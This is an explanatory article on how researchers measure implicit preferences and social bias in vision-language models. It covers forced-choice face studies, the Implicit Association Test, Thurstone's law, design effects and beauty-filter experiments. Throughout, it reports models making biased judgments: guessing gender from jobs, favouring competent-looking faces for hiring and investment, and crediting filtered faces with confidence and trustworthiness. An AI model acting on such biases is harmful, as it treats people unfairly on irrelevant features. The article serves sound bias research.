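# How Bias and Preference Tests Reveal Implicit Preferences in Vision-Language Models

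## What is an implicit preference in a model that sees images?

A vision-language model takes pictures and text as input and writes text in reply. Developers use these models in image search, content moderation and tools that describe a scene to people who cannot see it. Many of the pictures show people, so researchers test whether the models favour some people over others, but asking a model directly has become a poor way to find out.

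In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) gave four small open models computer-generated pictures of workers with no visible sign of gender. When asked what a florist was doing, Alibaba's Qwen2-VL never mentioned gender in its replies to the 60 pictures, using phrases such as "the person is arranging flowers". When told to guess in one word whether the florist was male or female, it answered "male" for 85 per cent of the same pictures, although about two-thirds of American florists are women.

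Researchers call the tendency behind the second answer an implicit preference, or an implicit bias. They borrowed "implicit" from psychology, where it has a fairly definite meaning, but in work on AI models the word has at least three meanings.

### From picture to answer

A vision-language model first divides a picture into a grid of small patches. Its vision encoder turns each patch into a list of numbers, and a connector converts these lists into visual tokens, which have the format that the language part of the model uses for words. (A token is the unit in which a language model handles text, usually a word or part of one.) The visual tokens and the tokens of the user's question pass through the same stack of layers. Each token is represented by a list of numbers, and each layer updates these lists using information from other tokens. The lists are the model's internal representations.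 After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the reply and repeats the step.

This last step helps explain how one model can give both florist answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that when a description names the figure, the model gives "person" a probability of 0.97, "man" 0.02 and "woman" 0.01. The description will say "person" nearly every time. A forced-choice question, which allows only the listed answers, removes the neutral word, so the two-to-one lean towards "man" now determines the reply. If the program always picks the most likely word, it will answer "male" every time. This is only a sketch, because a real forced-choice question changes the context and therefore the probabilities. Still, it is a reason not to read 85 per cent "male" answers as the strength of an association, because a slight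 lean repeated over many similar pictures could produce the same percentage.

A model's answer to a question about a picture may not come from the picture. In *When Words Speak Louder than Images*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trace vision-language models' tendency to follow language cues over visual evidence to statistical habits of the language component. A tester can check for this by asking the same question without an image, as Marin-Llobet and colleagues did.

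CLIP, an older and widely used model from OpenAI, is instead a contrastive encoder. It has one component for images and one for text, and each turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the image or text. Training moves each image's embedding towards the embedding of its own caption and away from those of other images' captions, so that similar things end up close together. The usual measure of closeness between two embeddings u and v is the cosine of the angle between them, u·v / (|u| |v|), which equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

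CLIP scores how well images match text and can retrieve the best matches, but it doesn't write text. In *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*, Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) put 374 words from ten categories of social bias into prompts and examined which photographs CLIP retrieved for each from a collection of faces. A preference in such a system is a pattern in whose photographs rank high for which words, and the encoder cannot refuse a prompt.

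Models that write can decline to answer, and many do so because of alignment training, which follows general training and teaches a model to be helpful and to avoid harmful or prejudiced answers. In a common version, people compare candidate replies, and the training makes the kind they prefer more likely. When asked about people, models trained this way respond in neutral terms or refuse. In *VisBias*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025) asked five models, all since superseded, to pick the income, education, politics and religion of a person in a photograph from a list. GPT-4V, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 refused. Yet all five answered when asked whether the person in one picture earned more, or had more education, than the person in another. Huang and colleagues score a refusal as unbiased, which is fair because the reply makes no biased judgment about the person, but the score doesn't show what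 the model would have picked.

A model's account of itself is no more reliable as evidence. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Mahzarin Banaji Is Probing the Black Box of LLMs*, Banaji, who co-authored the florist experiment and helped coin the term "implicit bias", asked ChatGPT in early 2023 what its implicit biases were. It replied, "I am a white male." A month later, it answered the same question by explaining that a machine has no biases beyond those it may have inherited from its training data. Banaji believes that the biases remained even though the description had changed. Two replies cannot establish that, but they do show that a model's self-description can change within a month.

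### Preference and bias

A preference is a stable tendency to choose one option over another. Most of the work in testing for one is checking that the tendency is stable. Suppose a model sees two photographs and must pick the better job candidate. Let p₁ be the share of trials in which it picks person A when A's picture comes first, and p₂ the share when A's picture comes second. A model that always picks the first picture has p₁ = 1 and p₂ = 0. The average is one half, so the model strongly favors the first position but has no preference between the two people. Only an average clearly above or below one half points to a preference. Counterbalancing means presenting each comparison in every order, so that a bias toward a position or an answer label cancels out.

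A preference may also be stable only under certain conditions, which a tester needs to report. Banaji and two colleagues had three text models pair the names of AI systems with pleasant or unpleasant words, and each model paired its own name with the pleasant ones. According to the Association for Psychological Science, the effect vanished when the team used the models through an API. The web version included a line identifying the model. Adding that line restored the preference, and replacing the model's name with a rival's shifted the preference to the rival. The preference therefore depended on both the model and its instructions, so a test result applies to that combination.

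Favouring one's own brand name is a preference but not a social bias. A preference becomes a social bias when it depends on a person's group, or on a personal feature that is irrelevant to the question. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) offer a test of irrelevance. They hold a person's profession and education constant and ask whether the remaining attribute should change a rational assessor's estimate of that person's expertise. Gender, race and socioeconomic status should not change it, but being a child rather than an adult should. The result depends on the question, since being a child is relevant to whether someone can practise law but not to whether they deserve a polite answer.

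Other researchers use "bias" more broadly. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, follow social psychology in using it for any stereotypical association, and they note that disciplines differ on this. The difference matters when a model has to guess. About 5 per cent of American firefighters are women, so "male" is the more likely answer for a firefighter in full gear, but it is also a stereotypical association. About 92 per cent of hairdressers are women, yet Qwen2-VL answered "male" for 88 per cent of the hairdressers whose gender was hidden. That answer is unlikely to be right, and it also runs against the stereotype of the job. The accuracy of a guess therefore doesn't show whether it is biased, so the two need separate scores.

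### The Implicit Association Test

In psychology, the term "implicit" is tied to a measurement procedure. *Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition* (Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz, 1998) introduces the procedure with a thought experiment. A person says "hello" to every male face and "goodbye" to every female face, then does the same with male and female names. Mixing the two tasks is easy. But if the rule is reversed for names only, so that "hello" goes with male faces and female names, most people would have to slow down considerably to avoid mistakes, because they already link faces and names of the same gender. The size of the slowdown measures the strength of that link.

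The Implicit Association Test replaces the spoken words with two keys, one for each hand. In the version about race it runs as follows.

1. First names appear one at a time. The participant presses the left key for names common among Black Americans and the right key for names common among White Americans.
2. Ordinary words appear. Pleasant ones go left, unpleasant ones right.
3. Names and words alternate. The left key now serves Black names and pleasant words, the right key White names and unpleasant words.
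4. The participant practises the names alone with the keys swapped.
5. Names and words alternate again, with White names and pleasant words on the left and Black names and unpleasant words on the right.

The score is the difference in average reaction time between the two combined tasks. Someone who is faster when White names share a key with pleasant words has, on this measure, a stronger association between the two. Greenwald and colleagues first tried the method on 32 students, using uncontroversial comparisons of flowers with insects and musical instruments with weapons. Students were slower when insects or weapons shared a key with pleasant words. The gap averaged 129 milliseconds for those who did this pairing first and 223 for those who did it second, so task order also had a large effect.

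The students also filled in questionnaires about the same things, and their answers correlated only weakly with their reaction times (an average correlation of 0.19). Greenwald and colleagues expected the two measures to diverge, but they also pointed out that nearly everyone likes flowers better than insects, which leaves little variation to correlate. Psychologists still dispute what the score measures. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) describes an interpretation that has gained ground, in which the score reflects which things a person has often encountered together rather than a hidden personal attitude. This interpretation extends easily to models, since their training also consists of learning which things go together.

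The human test's procedure does not carry over to models unchanged. A person slows down because two learned pairings compete for the same finger under time pressure. A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token whichever word it produces, and its response time depends on hardware, server traffic and reply length. The human test also relies on participants carrying a practiced rule from one block to the next, but a model handles separate prompts with no memory of earlier ones.

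Lee and Lai (2025), in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, therefore adapted the test for text models that write out intermediate steps before answering. They put all the category words into every prompt, told the model which pairing to follow, and counted the tokens in its intermediate steps instead of measuring response time. Four of five models wrote more when the pairing went against the usual association, such as men with family and women with career. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave reversed or inconsistent results, which Lee and Lai attributed to safety mechanisms that flagged sensitive pairings. If they are right, the token count reflects both the strength of an association and caution about the request.

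Other researchers measure distance. In an interview with Social Science Space, *Mahzarin Banaji on Social Cognition* (2026), Banaji describes the distance between words in a large body of text as a spatial analogue of her time-based measure. Still others count choices. Bai and colleagues, for example, have a text model assign one of two names to each word on a list. All of these are called association tests, but a distance, a token count and a share of choices are different quantities, and nobody can convert one into another.

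### Three uses of "implicit"

Some researchers call a preference implicit when it appears in a task about something else. Huang and colleagues have models describe photographs or complete a personal information form, then compare the words and entries across groups. This is an indirect test because the researchers don't ask the model to judge a person or group, as they would in a direct test. The evidence comes from comparing many outputs, since a single description that mentions a woman's blazer doesn't show a preference.

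Others use "implicit" for a preference that appears only when the model has to choose an answer. The florist guess is implicit in this sense, even though the question names gender openly. A forced choice makes even a model with no preference give an answer, but such a model's answers should be scattered or follow the order of the options. A tester can check for both patterns to see whether the forced choice created the apparent preference. The prompt that Marin-Llobet and colleagues report puts "male" before "female", which may have raised the share of male answers, but this order cannot explain why all four models labelled most makeup artists female.

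"Implicit" can also describe something present in a model's internal representations but absent from its answer. Fuentes and Mueller work with text models and build a direction, e, that stands for expertise. They average the internal representations of sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and subtract the average for beginners' sentences. For a new prompt with internal representation h, the expertise score is the length of h along e, or h·e / |e|. These scores varied more across demographic groups than the reading level of the models' answers did.

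A number inside a network may not influence what the model does, so Fuentes and Mueller tested whether the expertise direction affects decisions. They added it to the internal representations of a small Google model while the model judged job applicants. The share it recommended hiring rose from about 50 to 75 per cent, and subtracting the direction cut the share to 25 per cent. The direction can therefore change decisions, but this result does not show whether the much smaller differences that ordinarily occur between groups also do so. Such experiments require access to a model's internals, which the makers of the leading commercial models do not give to the public.

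A finding in one of these senses does not imply a finding in the others. A model may describe men and women in different words and still pick them equally often in a forced choice. Other papers use "implicit" differently. In *ImplicitBBQ* (2026), a text-only benchmark, it describes the prompt, which hints at a person's group through characteristics instead of naming it. Photographs nearly always present a group that way, so under this definition almost every test with pictures of people would count as implicit. In *Implicit Bias in LLMs*, Lin and Li (2025) sort the research by task, into word association, generated text and decisions, which leaves open whether a direct question would have revealed the same preference.

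None of the three uses requires a mind, conscious or unconscious. Greenwald and colleagues define an implicit attitude partly by the person's lack of awareness of it, and Huang and colleagues apply the idea to models, using "explicit" for conscious bias and "implicit" for subconscious bias. But the experiments by Huang and colleagues measure only replies to different tasks, not awareness. Bai and colleagues state that they do not intend to anthropomorphize the systems they test, while Banaji says in the interview with Social Science Space that developers have created "two kinds of thought" in these machines. The florist experiment doesn't depend on her claim, because a program with no thoughts could also produce "the person" for one prompt and "male" for another.

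## Which of two strangers' faces does a model favour?

A forced choice between two faces needs only two portraits and a question about which person has more of some trait. People answer such questions quickly and confidently, although psychologists have found that the answers have little or no basis in fact. In *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases*, Lehr, Lothe and Banaji (2026) gave this task to four vision-language models in 13 experiments with nearly 8,000 trials. More than half of the trials used OpenAI's GPT-4o, and none of the four is now its maker's newest model. The models saw only the faces, which gave them no good reason to choose either person.

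### Building the pairs

Other psychologists generated the human faces by computer for research on people. They collected ratings of many faces and worked out which features of shape and texture went with a high rating for a trait. They then altered those features step by step in each base face, producing a series of versions from the least to the most competent-looking (or trustworthy-looking). The distances between versions are known and are expressed in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely values spread around their average.

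For each trait, Lehr and colleagues took three pairs from each of ten base faces, with the two versions of the face 2, 4 or 6 SD apart. At 2 SD the versions look much alike. In the first experiment GPT-4o judged each of the 30 competence pairs 20 times. The question was which person was more competent in ten trials and which was more incompetent in the other ten, and each face came first in half of the trials. Changing the wording is also a safeguard, because a model that always named the more striking face would score only 50 per cent.

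The score is the share of trials in which the model picks the "expected" face, the one people would typically pick according to the earlier research. Later experiments with GPT-4o changed the question or the faces. Two used related words, such as "lazy" and "sincere". One used pictures of rhesus macaques that people had rated as nice or mean, and asked which monkey was more trustworthy. Another asked which person was more likely to be a serial killer, to be arrested for human trafficking or to defraud the public with a Ponzi scheme. The last asked GPT-4o to choose a university president, a startup founder to invest in and a manager for the researchers' retirement savings.

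GPT-4o picked the expected face at these rates, in per cent:

| Question | Trials | All pairs | 6 SD apart | 4 SD apart | 2 SD apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 600 | 87.83 | 98.00 | 95.50 | 70.00 |
| Trustworthiness | 600 | 72.67 | 97.00 | 68.00 | 53.00 |
| Words related to competence | 1,080 | 74.63 | 85.56 | 81.39 | 56.94 |
| Words related to trustworthiness | 1,080 | 73.33 | 91.39 | 71.67 | 56.94 |
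| Trustworthiness of macaques | 150 | 66.00 | – | – | – |
| Serious crimes | 540 | 68.70 | 91.11 | 62.22 | 52.78 |
| Hiring and investment | 540 | 75.19 | 89.44 | 87.78 | 48.33 |

The rates are high for very different faces and drop towards 50%, the level expected from random guessing, as the faces become more alike. This gradient is good evidence that GPT-4o was responding to facial features. Lehr and colleagues also use it to argue against memorisation, since a model that had memorised labelled faces should tell similar faces apart as easily as very different ones. When they showed GPT-4o each human face and asked where it came from, it often recognised that the image was computer-generated but never named the source. They acknowledge that memorisation remains possible. Articles on face perception print such faces in ordered rows, and a model could learn a graded ranking from those.

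The results for related words add less evidence than they seem to. In 2008, Oosterhof and Todorov, who made the trustworthiness faces, proposed the valence-dominance model, in which people's many judgments of a face largely reduce to how well-meaning and how dominant the person looks. If something similar holds for GPT-4o, then the questions about "warm", "sincere" and "trustworthy" measure nearly the same thing.

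### The odds ratio, and three newer models

Lehr and colleagues also report each rate as an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the number of times it happens divided by the number of times it doesn't. In the first experiment, GPT-4o picked the expected face in 527 of 600 trials and the other face in 73, so the odds were 527/73, or 7.22. A model choosing at random has odds of 1, so the odds ratio against chance is also 7.22. Lehr and colleagues count an odds ratio above 4 as a large effect.

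Odds ratios grow very fast as the share of expected choices nears 100 per cent. GPT-4o made 191 expected choices out of 200 at 4 SD and 196 at 6 SD. That difference of five trials more than doubled the odds ratio, from 21 to 49. Percentages are a safer guide in this range.

Three newer models, all of which generate intermediate reasoning before they answer, repeated the competence and decision experiments. Their rates of expected choices, again in per cent, were mostly higher than GPT-4o's:

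| Model | Competence, all pairs | Competence, 2 SD | Decisions, all pairs | Decisions, 2 SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.83 | 70.00 | 75.19 | 48.33 |
| GPT-5 | 94.33 | 84.00 | 97.04 | 91.11 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 95.67 | 87.00 | 87.04 | 76.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.00 | 78.50 | 89.41 | 69.49 |

About two-thirds of GPT-5's lead over GPT-4o on decisions comes from the closest pairs. A model can score higher on these pairs because it detects smaller differences between faces or because it gives those differences more weight, and the rate alone doesn't show which. GPT-4o's results suggest that both matter. When asked about competence, it picked the expected face in 70 per cent of the closest pairs, so it could often detect the difference. But its hiring and investment choices for the same pairs were no better than chance. Lehr and colleagues suspect that more advanced models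 learn human biases more precisely.

These decisions were also based only on two faces. A real recruiter would supply a CV, and GPT-5's 97 per cent doesn't show how often a face would outweigh one. Still, GPT-5 could have answered that a face is no basis for hiring anybody, but it almost always named the more competent-looking person.

Lehr has a professional interest in how employers use AI. The article lists Lehr's affiliation as Cangrade, a company that sells AI-powered candidate screening, Lothe's as Carnegie Mellon University and Banaji's as Harvard. Cangrade's *Leadership Team* page lists Lehr as a founder and science consultant. According to the company's profile of its chief executive, *Gershon Goren*, its tools have supported hiring decisions for over 10 million candidates. Lehr and colleagues warn of the "recklessness of using language models in selection contexts", which bears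 on Cangrade's own market. They have published the raw data and the transcripts of all the model conversations, so anyone can recount the choices.

### Thurstone's law and the comparison with people

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a way to connect how often people choose something with how strongly they favour it, the law of comparative judgment. Suppose that each look at face A produces an impression of competence, which varies from one occasion to the next around an average μ_A with a standard deviation σ_A. Face B does the same with μ_B and σ_B. The viewer picks whichever face makes the stronger impression at that moment. If the impressions follow bell curves, the probability of choosing A is

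P(A over B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B) )

Here ρ is the correlation between the two impressions, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, so Φ(0) = 0.50 and Φ(1) = 0.84. The result depends on the gap between the averages relative to the noise.

Lehr and colleagues needed the law because no people had made the same forced choices as GPT-4o. In an earlier study, people had rated the competence faces one by one on a nine-point scale. In an invented example of how ratings become a choice rate, face A averages 5.6, face B averages 5.0, both have a standard deviation of 1.5, and ρ is zero. The difference in means is 0.6, and the standard deviation of the difference is √(2.25 + 2.25) = 2.12. The ratio is 0.28, and Φ(0.28) is about 0.61, so people should choose A about 61 per cent of the time. Using methods based on this law, Lehr and colleagues estimated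 that people would pick the expected face in 62.65 per cent of trials, while GPT-4o picked it in 87.83 per cent. For the most distant pairs, the figures were 64 per cent for people and 98 per cent for GPT-4o.

They present this as a demonstration, not a precise comparison, because it does not exactly replicate a human study. Judging by the formula, the estimate could mislead because some people give everyone high marks. In separate ratings, that habit widens the spread for both faces and so counts as noise, but it would cancel out if the same person compared the two faces side by side. In the example, raising the correlation ρ from 0 to 0.8 moves the predicted rate from 61 to 74 per cent, so an estimate that ignores it can make people look less consistent than they would be in the actual task.

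The comparison is also weakened because the human figure pools many people who disagree with one another, while the model's figure comes from one system questioned repeatedly. A second comparison has the same weakness. GPT-4o rated versions of three of the base faces on the nine-point scale, 50 times per face, and the degree of morphing explained 81 per cent of the variance in its ratings but under 4 per cent in people's. Explained variance depends on how much ratings scatter as well as how steeply they rise, so a model whose ratings rose by only half a point across the row would still score close to 100 per cent if its ratings of each face never varied.

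The human raters often judged the most extreme faces less competent than more moderate ones, whereas GPT-4o consistently rated the extremes highest. Its ratings tracked the dimension more closely than those of the people whose ratings had defined it. Lehr and colleagues leave open whether this is a stronger bias or a more uniform one. They also suggest that people may hide some of their own bias in such studies, which would make the measured human bias too low.

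Inverting Thurstone's law to estimate the strength of a model's preference from its choices works only if the choices contain some noise. Always taking the model's most likely answer removes much of that noise. GPT-5 chose the expected face in all its decision trials at 4 and 6 SD. The formula gives an infinite distance for a rate of 100 per cent, so the strength of GPT-5's preference in those pairs is unknown.

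### Did the forced choice create the preference?

Forced choice alone cannot explain the direction of these results, because the counterbalanced order would have kept a model without a preference near 50 per cent. Having to choose could still have made a weak preference look strong, and the prompts added some pressure by telling the model to rely on its instincts when uncertain.

Text-only experiments indicate that leaving out a neutral option can hide many neutral answers. *Mind the Gap* (2026) offered 24 language models the extra answers "equal preference" and "depends". When asked to state their preferences, the models gave one of these answers in 48 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the model. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) added "prefer not to answer" to two-option questions about social groups, and the balance among the remaining answers rarely shifted by more than five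 percentage points. These results are compatible, since a neutral option may draw many answers without changing which way the others lean. With a neutral option, GPT-4o might have called most of the face pairs undecidable and still favoured the same faces in the rest.

A neutral option is an imperfect test of preference, because a model that passes over it may simply be bad at using it. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models on selection problems that sometimes had no valid answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose "none of the above" in only 3 per cent of the cases where that was correct, while the other three did so in 56 to 61 per cent.

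The rating experiment is Lehr and colleagues' best reply. A model with no preference could have given every face a 5 on the nine-point scale, but GPT-4o's ratings rose with the degree of morphing. This settles the direction of its competence judgments. The results on the hiring and crime questions are less certain, because the rating experiment covered only competence.

Those questions also lacked the reversed wording. In the four experiments that used both kinds of wording, GPT-4o made the expected choice 80.36 per cent of the time for positive traits and 72.08 per cent for negative ones. Lehr and colleagues liken the difference to human politeness. It could also arise because GPT-4o slightly favours the higher-ranked face whatever the question. It named that face in 80 per cent of trials when asked for the better person and in 28 per cent when asked for the worse, an average of 54 per cent,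 whereas without such a tendency the average would be 50. If this explains the difference, the hiring rate, which is based only on positive questions, is a few points too high, and the crime rate is a few points too low.

### Six hundred trials on ten faces

Lehr and colleagues compared each result with chance using a binomial test, which assumes that trials are independent, like coin tosses. But the 600 competence judgments covered only 30 pairs, and if GPT-4o favours one face in a pair once, it will probably favour it in the other 19 trials with that pair. The judgments are therefore not 600 independent pieces of evidence. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) uses the term "pseudoreplication" for treating such answers as independent.

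Statisticians measure this problem with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) gives as 1 + r(n − 1). Here n is the average number of answers per item, and r measures how alike the answers to one item are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent answers. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of flattery in Google's Gemini models, 8,830 answers came from only 350 prompts. With an r of 0.171, the design effect was 5.15, so the answers were equivalent to about 1,716 independent ones.

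In the competence experiment, n is 20. If r were 0.5, the design effect would be 10.5, and the 600 trials would be equivalent to about 57 independent ones. Even if r were 1, they would be equivalent to 30, and 88 per cent of 30 is still far above chance. The main finding therefore holds despite the objection, at least for these pairs.

Some of the smaller effects may not hold up once repeated trials are taken into account. For each of the two sets of related words, GPT-4o picked the expected face in 56.94 per cent of 360 trials, which used only the ten closest pairs. If the model were guessing, the binomial test gives a probability of 0.0097 for a result at least that far from 50 per cent, but the test assumes that the trials are independent. If answers for the same pair had a correlation (r) of only 0.1, the 360 trials would be equivalent to about 80 independent ones, and the probability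 would rise to roughly 0.2, too high to be evidence of a preference. Lehr and colleagues corrected for having run many tests, but that correction doesn't address repeated trials.

The macaque result is even more fragile. The test paired each of five "nice" monkeys with each of five "mean" ones and ran each pair six times, so every monkey appears in 30 of the 150 trials. If GPT-4o always rejected one especially mean-looking monkey, always chose one especially nice-looking one and guessed at random in the remaining trials, it would make the expected choice in about 68 per cent of trials, slightly more than the 66 per cent observed. Two unusual photographs could therefore produce the whole effect, so the result is weak support for the claim that GPT-4o applies a general idea of a trustworthy face to another species.

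The human faces are a small sample too. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) describes the "fixed-effect fallacy", in which researchers treat the items they happened to use as if no others existed. The ten base faces per trait represent all the faces a model might be shown, and more trials with the same ten would not make them more representative. *GYROval* cites a rule of thumb that the usual statistical corrections for grouped data need about 50 clusters to be reliable. A simpler check is to average the trials for each base face and count how many of the ten averages lean the expected way. If a coin toss decided the direction of each average, all ten would lean that way once in 1,024 attempts.

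### The questions that GPT-4o refused

For the crime experiment, Lehr and colleagues tested a larger pool of questions and dropped those that GPT-4o would not answer. They chose the questions before looking at which faces it favoured, so the selection did not favour questions with biased answers. However, the 68.70 per cent figure describes only GPT-4o's choices on three questions it was willing to answer, and it cannot show how often the model answers questions about crime in general.

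Models refuse some other questions about two strangers far more often. In *Physiognomy Revisited*, Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026) asked one OpenAI and one Google model which of two people, shown as computer-generated faces, was more likely to be gay. The models refused 91 and 92 per cent of the time. Lehr and colleagues tested different models, so the topic may not be the only cause of the difference in refusals. The difference does fit their proposed explanation that alignment training has targeted well-known kinds of prejudice, such as those about race and gender, but not judging character by facial structure.

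### Gender, race and earlier evidence

Gender may nevertheless enter through the faces. The competence faces come from research by Oh, Buck and Todorov, who found that people tend to see more masculine faces as more competent. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Gender Bias Sways How We Perceive Competence in Faces*, this held throughout for male faces but only up to a point for female faces, beyond which more masculine faces looked less competent. A model that picks the more competent-looking version of a face is therefore often picking the more masculine one. Lehr and colleagues suggest this could lead to gender bias even in models that avoid openly sexist statements. Their experiments do not test this directly, because each pair shows two versions of the same base face and no trial compares a man with a woman.

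The same design leaves race out of the comparison. The article's main text does not describe the race or gender of the base faces, and Lehr and colleagues recommend that future studies use faces that differ in gender and ethnicity.

An earlier study of ChatGPT, *Comparing ChatGPT with human judgements of social traits from face photographs* (Kramer, 2025), did include a test of race. It used an existing set of faces that people had already rated. When shown one high-rated and one low-rated face, ChatGPT agreed with the human ratings for most pairs on attractiveness, dominance and trustworthiness. It also judged more attractive people to be more confident, intelligent and sociable. Kramer submitted the study in November 2024, before GPT-5, so the alignment with human impressions is not limited to recent models or to morphed faces.

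For race, Kramer tested only for a bias extreme enough to override the difference in the two faces' ratings. PsyPost's *ChatGPT's social trait judgments align with human impressions, study finds* reports that ChatGPT chose the higher-rated person in 58 of 60 such comparisons. That rules out a model that always prefers one race, but the test could easily miss a modest preference, because it would seldom reverse a choice when one face was rated clearly higher.

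## Does a model's judgment change when only one feature of the person changes?

Photographs of two different people differ in many ways at once. If a model calls the man in one picture a doctor and the woman in the other a nurse, the cause could be gender, age, clothing or lighting. To isolate the effect of one feature, such as gender or attractiveness, researchers use a counterfactual image pair, which is two pictures that should be identical except for that feature. They ask a model the same question about both pictures and attribute any consistent difference between the answers to that feature.

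Lehr and colleagues also used pairs of this kind, made from morphed faces, but they showed the model both versions together and made it pick one. Most of the experiments below use one picture per prompt, so the model can give both versions the same answer. Showing the pictures separately works better with models than with people, because models keep no memory between prompts, while people may notice the retouched face and adjust their second answer.

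### Scoring a pair

*Beauty and the Bias* (Gulati, D'Incà and colleagues, 2025), the largest experiment on attractiveness, compared models' answers about people with and without a beauty filter.

1. They gave the model one picture and asked it to choose between two answers, for example whether the person was "(a) confident or (b) insecure".
2. They repeated the question in four orders. Either word can come first, and the closing instruction can ask for "(a) or (b)" or for "(b) or (a)".
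3. They ran all four orders with three random seeds, which are numbers that fix the element of chance in the model's replies. This gave 12 answers per picture.
4. They scored the picture by the share of the 12 answers that named one chosen option, here "confident".

The next step is to compare the scores. Suppose six people go through this procedure, with these invented results:

| Person | "Confident" answers out of 12, original | With filter | Change |
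|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | +4 |
| 2 | 9 | 8 | −1 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | +5 |
| 4 | 1 | 7 | +6 |
| 5 | 8 | 11 | +3 |
| 6 | 10 | 12 | +2 |

The average score rises from 49 to 75 per cent. A paired test, such as the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, ranks the changes in the last column by size, ignoring the sign, so the −1 gets rank 1 and the +6 gets rank 6. The ranks of the increases add up to 20, and the single decrease contributes 1. If the filter made no difference, each score would be equally likely to rise or fall, which gives 64 equally likely patterns of signs. Only four of them are at least this lopsided, so the probability is 4/64, or about 0.06.

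A test that ignores the pairing compares the six original scores as a group with the six filtered ones. Scores vary so much from person to person that the two groups overlap, and the same data give a probability of about 0.15. Gulati and colleagues used a test of this kind, the Kruskal–Wallis test, for their main results. Ignoring the pairing usually makes a real effect harder to detect with pairs like these, so it is unlikely to have inflated their findings.

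### 462 people with and without a beauty filter

The photographs came from two collections made for research on face perception. One covers six racial groups and the other covers three age groups. Everyone wears the same clothes and a neutral expression, against a uniform background. A filter from a popular selfie app produced the second version of each face. At least 25 people had rated the attractiveness of the face in each picture. The filter raised the rating of 96.1 per cent of the faces and lowered none.

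Gulati and colleagues tested seven open models with roughly 4 to 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They left out closed models such as GPT-4, partly because the photographs' licences forbid using them with such models. The 91 questions, called scenarios, covered 39 pairs of jobs, 41 pairs of traits and 11 pairs of circumstances, such as rich or poor. Across all pictures, orders, seeds and models, they made just over seven million prompts.

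The paper's abstract reports that attractiveness affected the answers in 86.2 per cent of scenarios on average. It also reports a halo effect, the tendency to credit attractive people with unrelated good qualities, in 94.8 per cent of the relevant scenarios. The paper's results table gives lower figures, 83.8 and 92.6 per cent, which match the averages of the individual models' results. Even 92.6 per cent is slightly too high for the halo effect, because it includes four results in which the filter made the good trait less likely. Without those four, the effect appears in 210 of 231 combinations of model and scenario, or 91 per cent.

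These percentages count scenarios in which the scores differed by more than chance would explain, not how often the filter changed an answer. With 462 faces, even a small difference can be statistically significant. Google's Gemma 3 called people "accepting" rather than "racist" in 69 per cent of answers about the original faces and 71 per cent with the filter. That counts as one affected scenario, and so does the jump from 10 to 54 per cent for "professional" rather than "amateur".

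The average scores are more informative. In this table, each cell gives the percentage of answers that named the good trait, without and then with the filter:

| Model | Confident, not insecure | Trustworthy, not untrustworthy | Honest, not sleazy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 39 → 69 | 48 → 79 | 67 → 72 |
| Phi 3.5 | 43 → 90 | 46 → 61 | 83 → 90 |
| DeepSeek | 57 → 87 | 72 → 80 | 84 → 82 |
| Molmo | 54 → 81 | 66 → 76 | 62 → 63 |
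| Qwen2 | 40 → 69 | 64 → 78 | 80 → 81 |
| Pixtral | 42 → 82 | 67 → 87 | 79 → 90 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 39 → 84 | 76 → 93 | 84 → 89 |

The models show a halo effect, but its size depends heavily on the trait. Averaged over the seven models, the filter added 35 percentage points for confidence, 16 for trustworthiness and only 4 for honesty. Scores that were already near 100 do not fully explain the small effect on honesty, because Molmo's answers described the unfiltered people as honest only 62 per cent of the time, and the filter added just one point.

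### Gender, age and race in the same data

Gulati and colleagues also compared the answers by group. On average, scores differed significantly by gender in 76 per cent of scenarios, by age in 69 per cent and by race in 62 per cent. These comparisons are between different people, so they control for less than a counterfactual pair does, although the matching clothes and backgrounds rule out some other explanations.

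For 19 job pairs, the models chose between an occupation stereotyped as male and one stereotyped as female. Gender made a significant difference in 93.2 per cent of the combinations of model and job pair, and all of these differences matched the stereotype. Gemma 3, for example, chose "chemical engineer" over "pharmacist" in 93 per cent of its answers about men and 50 per cent of those about women. Race had a less consistent effect. Of 84 combinations of model and racially stereotyped job pair, 30 showed a significant difference, and 28 of those matched the stereotype. The models were least likely to label White people "immigrant" or "foreign" and most likely to apply those labels to Indian people. They called Black people "educated" least often, but that difference was small.

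The filter affected answers about women more than answers about men in all seven models. Applying it to everyone widened the differences between men and women in five models and narrowed the differences by race in three. The filter had the weakest effect for Asian and Black faces. This could mean that the models favor attractive faces less in those groups, or that the filter changed those faces less. Comparing the models' answers alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

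### Do models and people agree on who is attractive?

The halo interpretation depends on models detecting roughly what people mean by attractiveness. Grandas, Cely-Acosta and colleagues (2026), in *Beauty is in the AI of the beholder*, tested this with 102 unedited photographs that 2,513 people had already rated from 1 ("much less attractive than average") to 7 ("much more attractive than average"). Four commercial models rated each face several times on the same scale, each time in a separate prompt.

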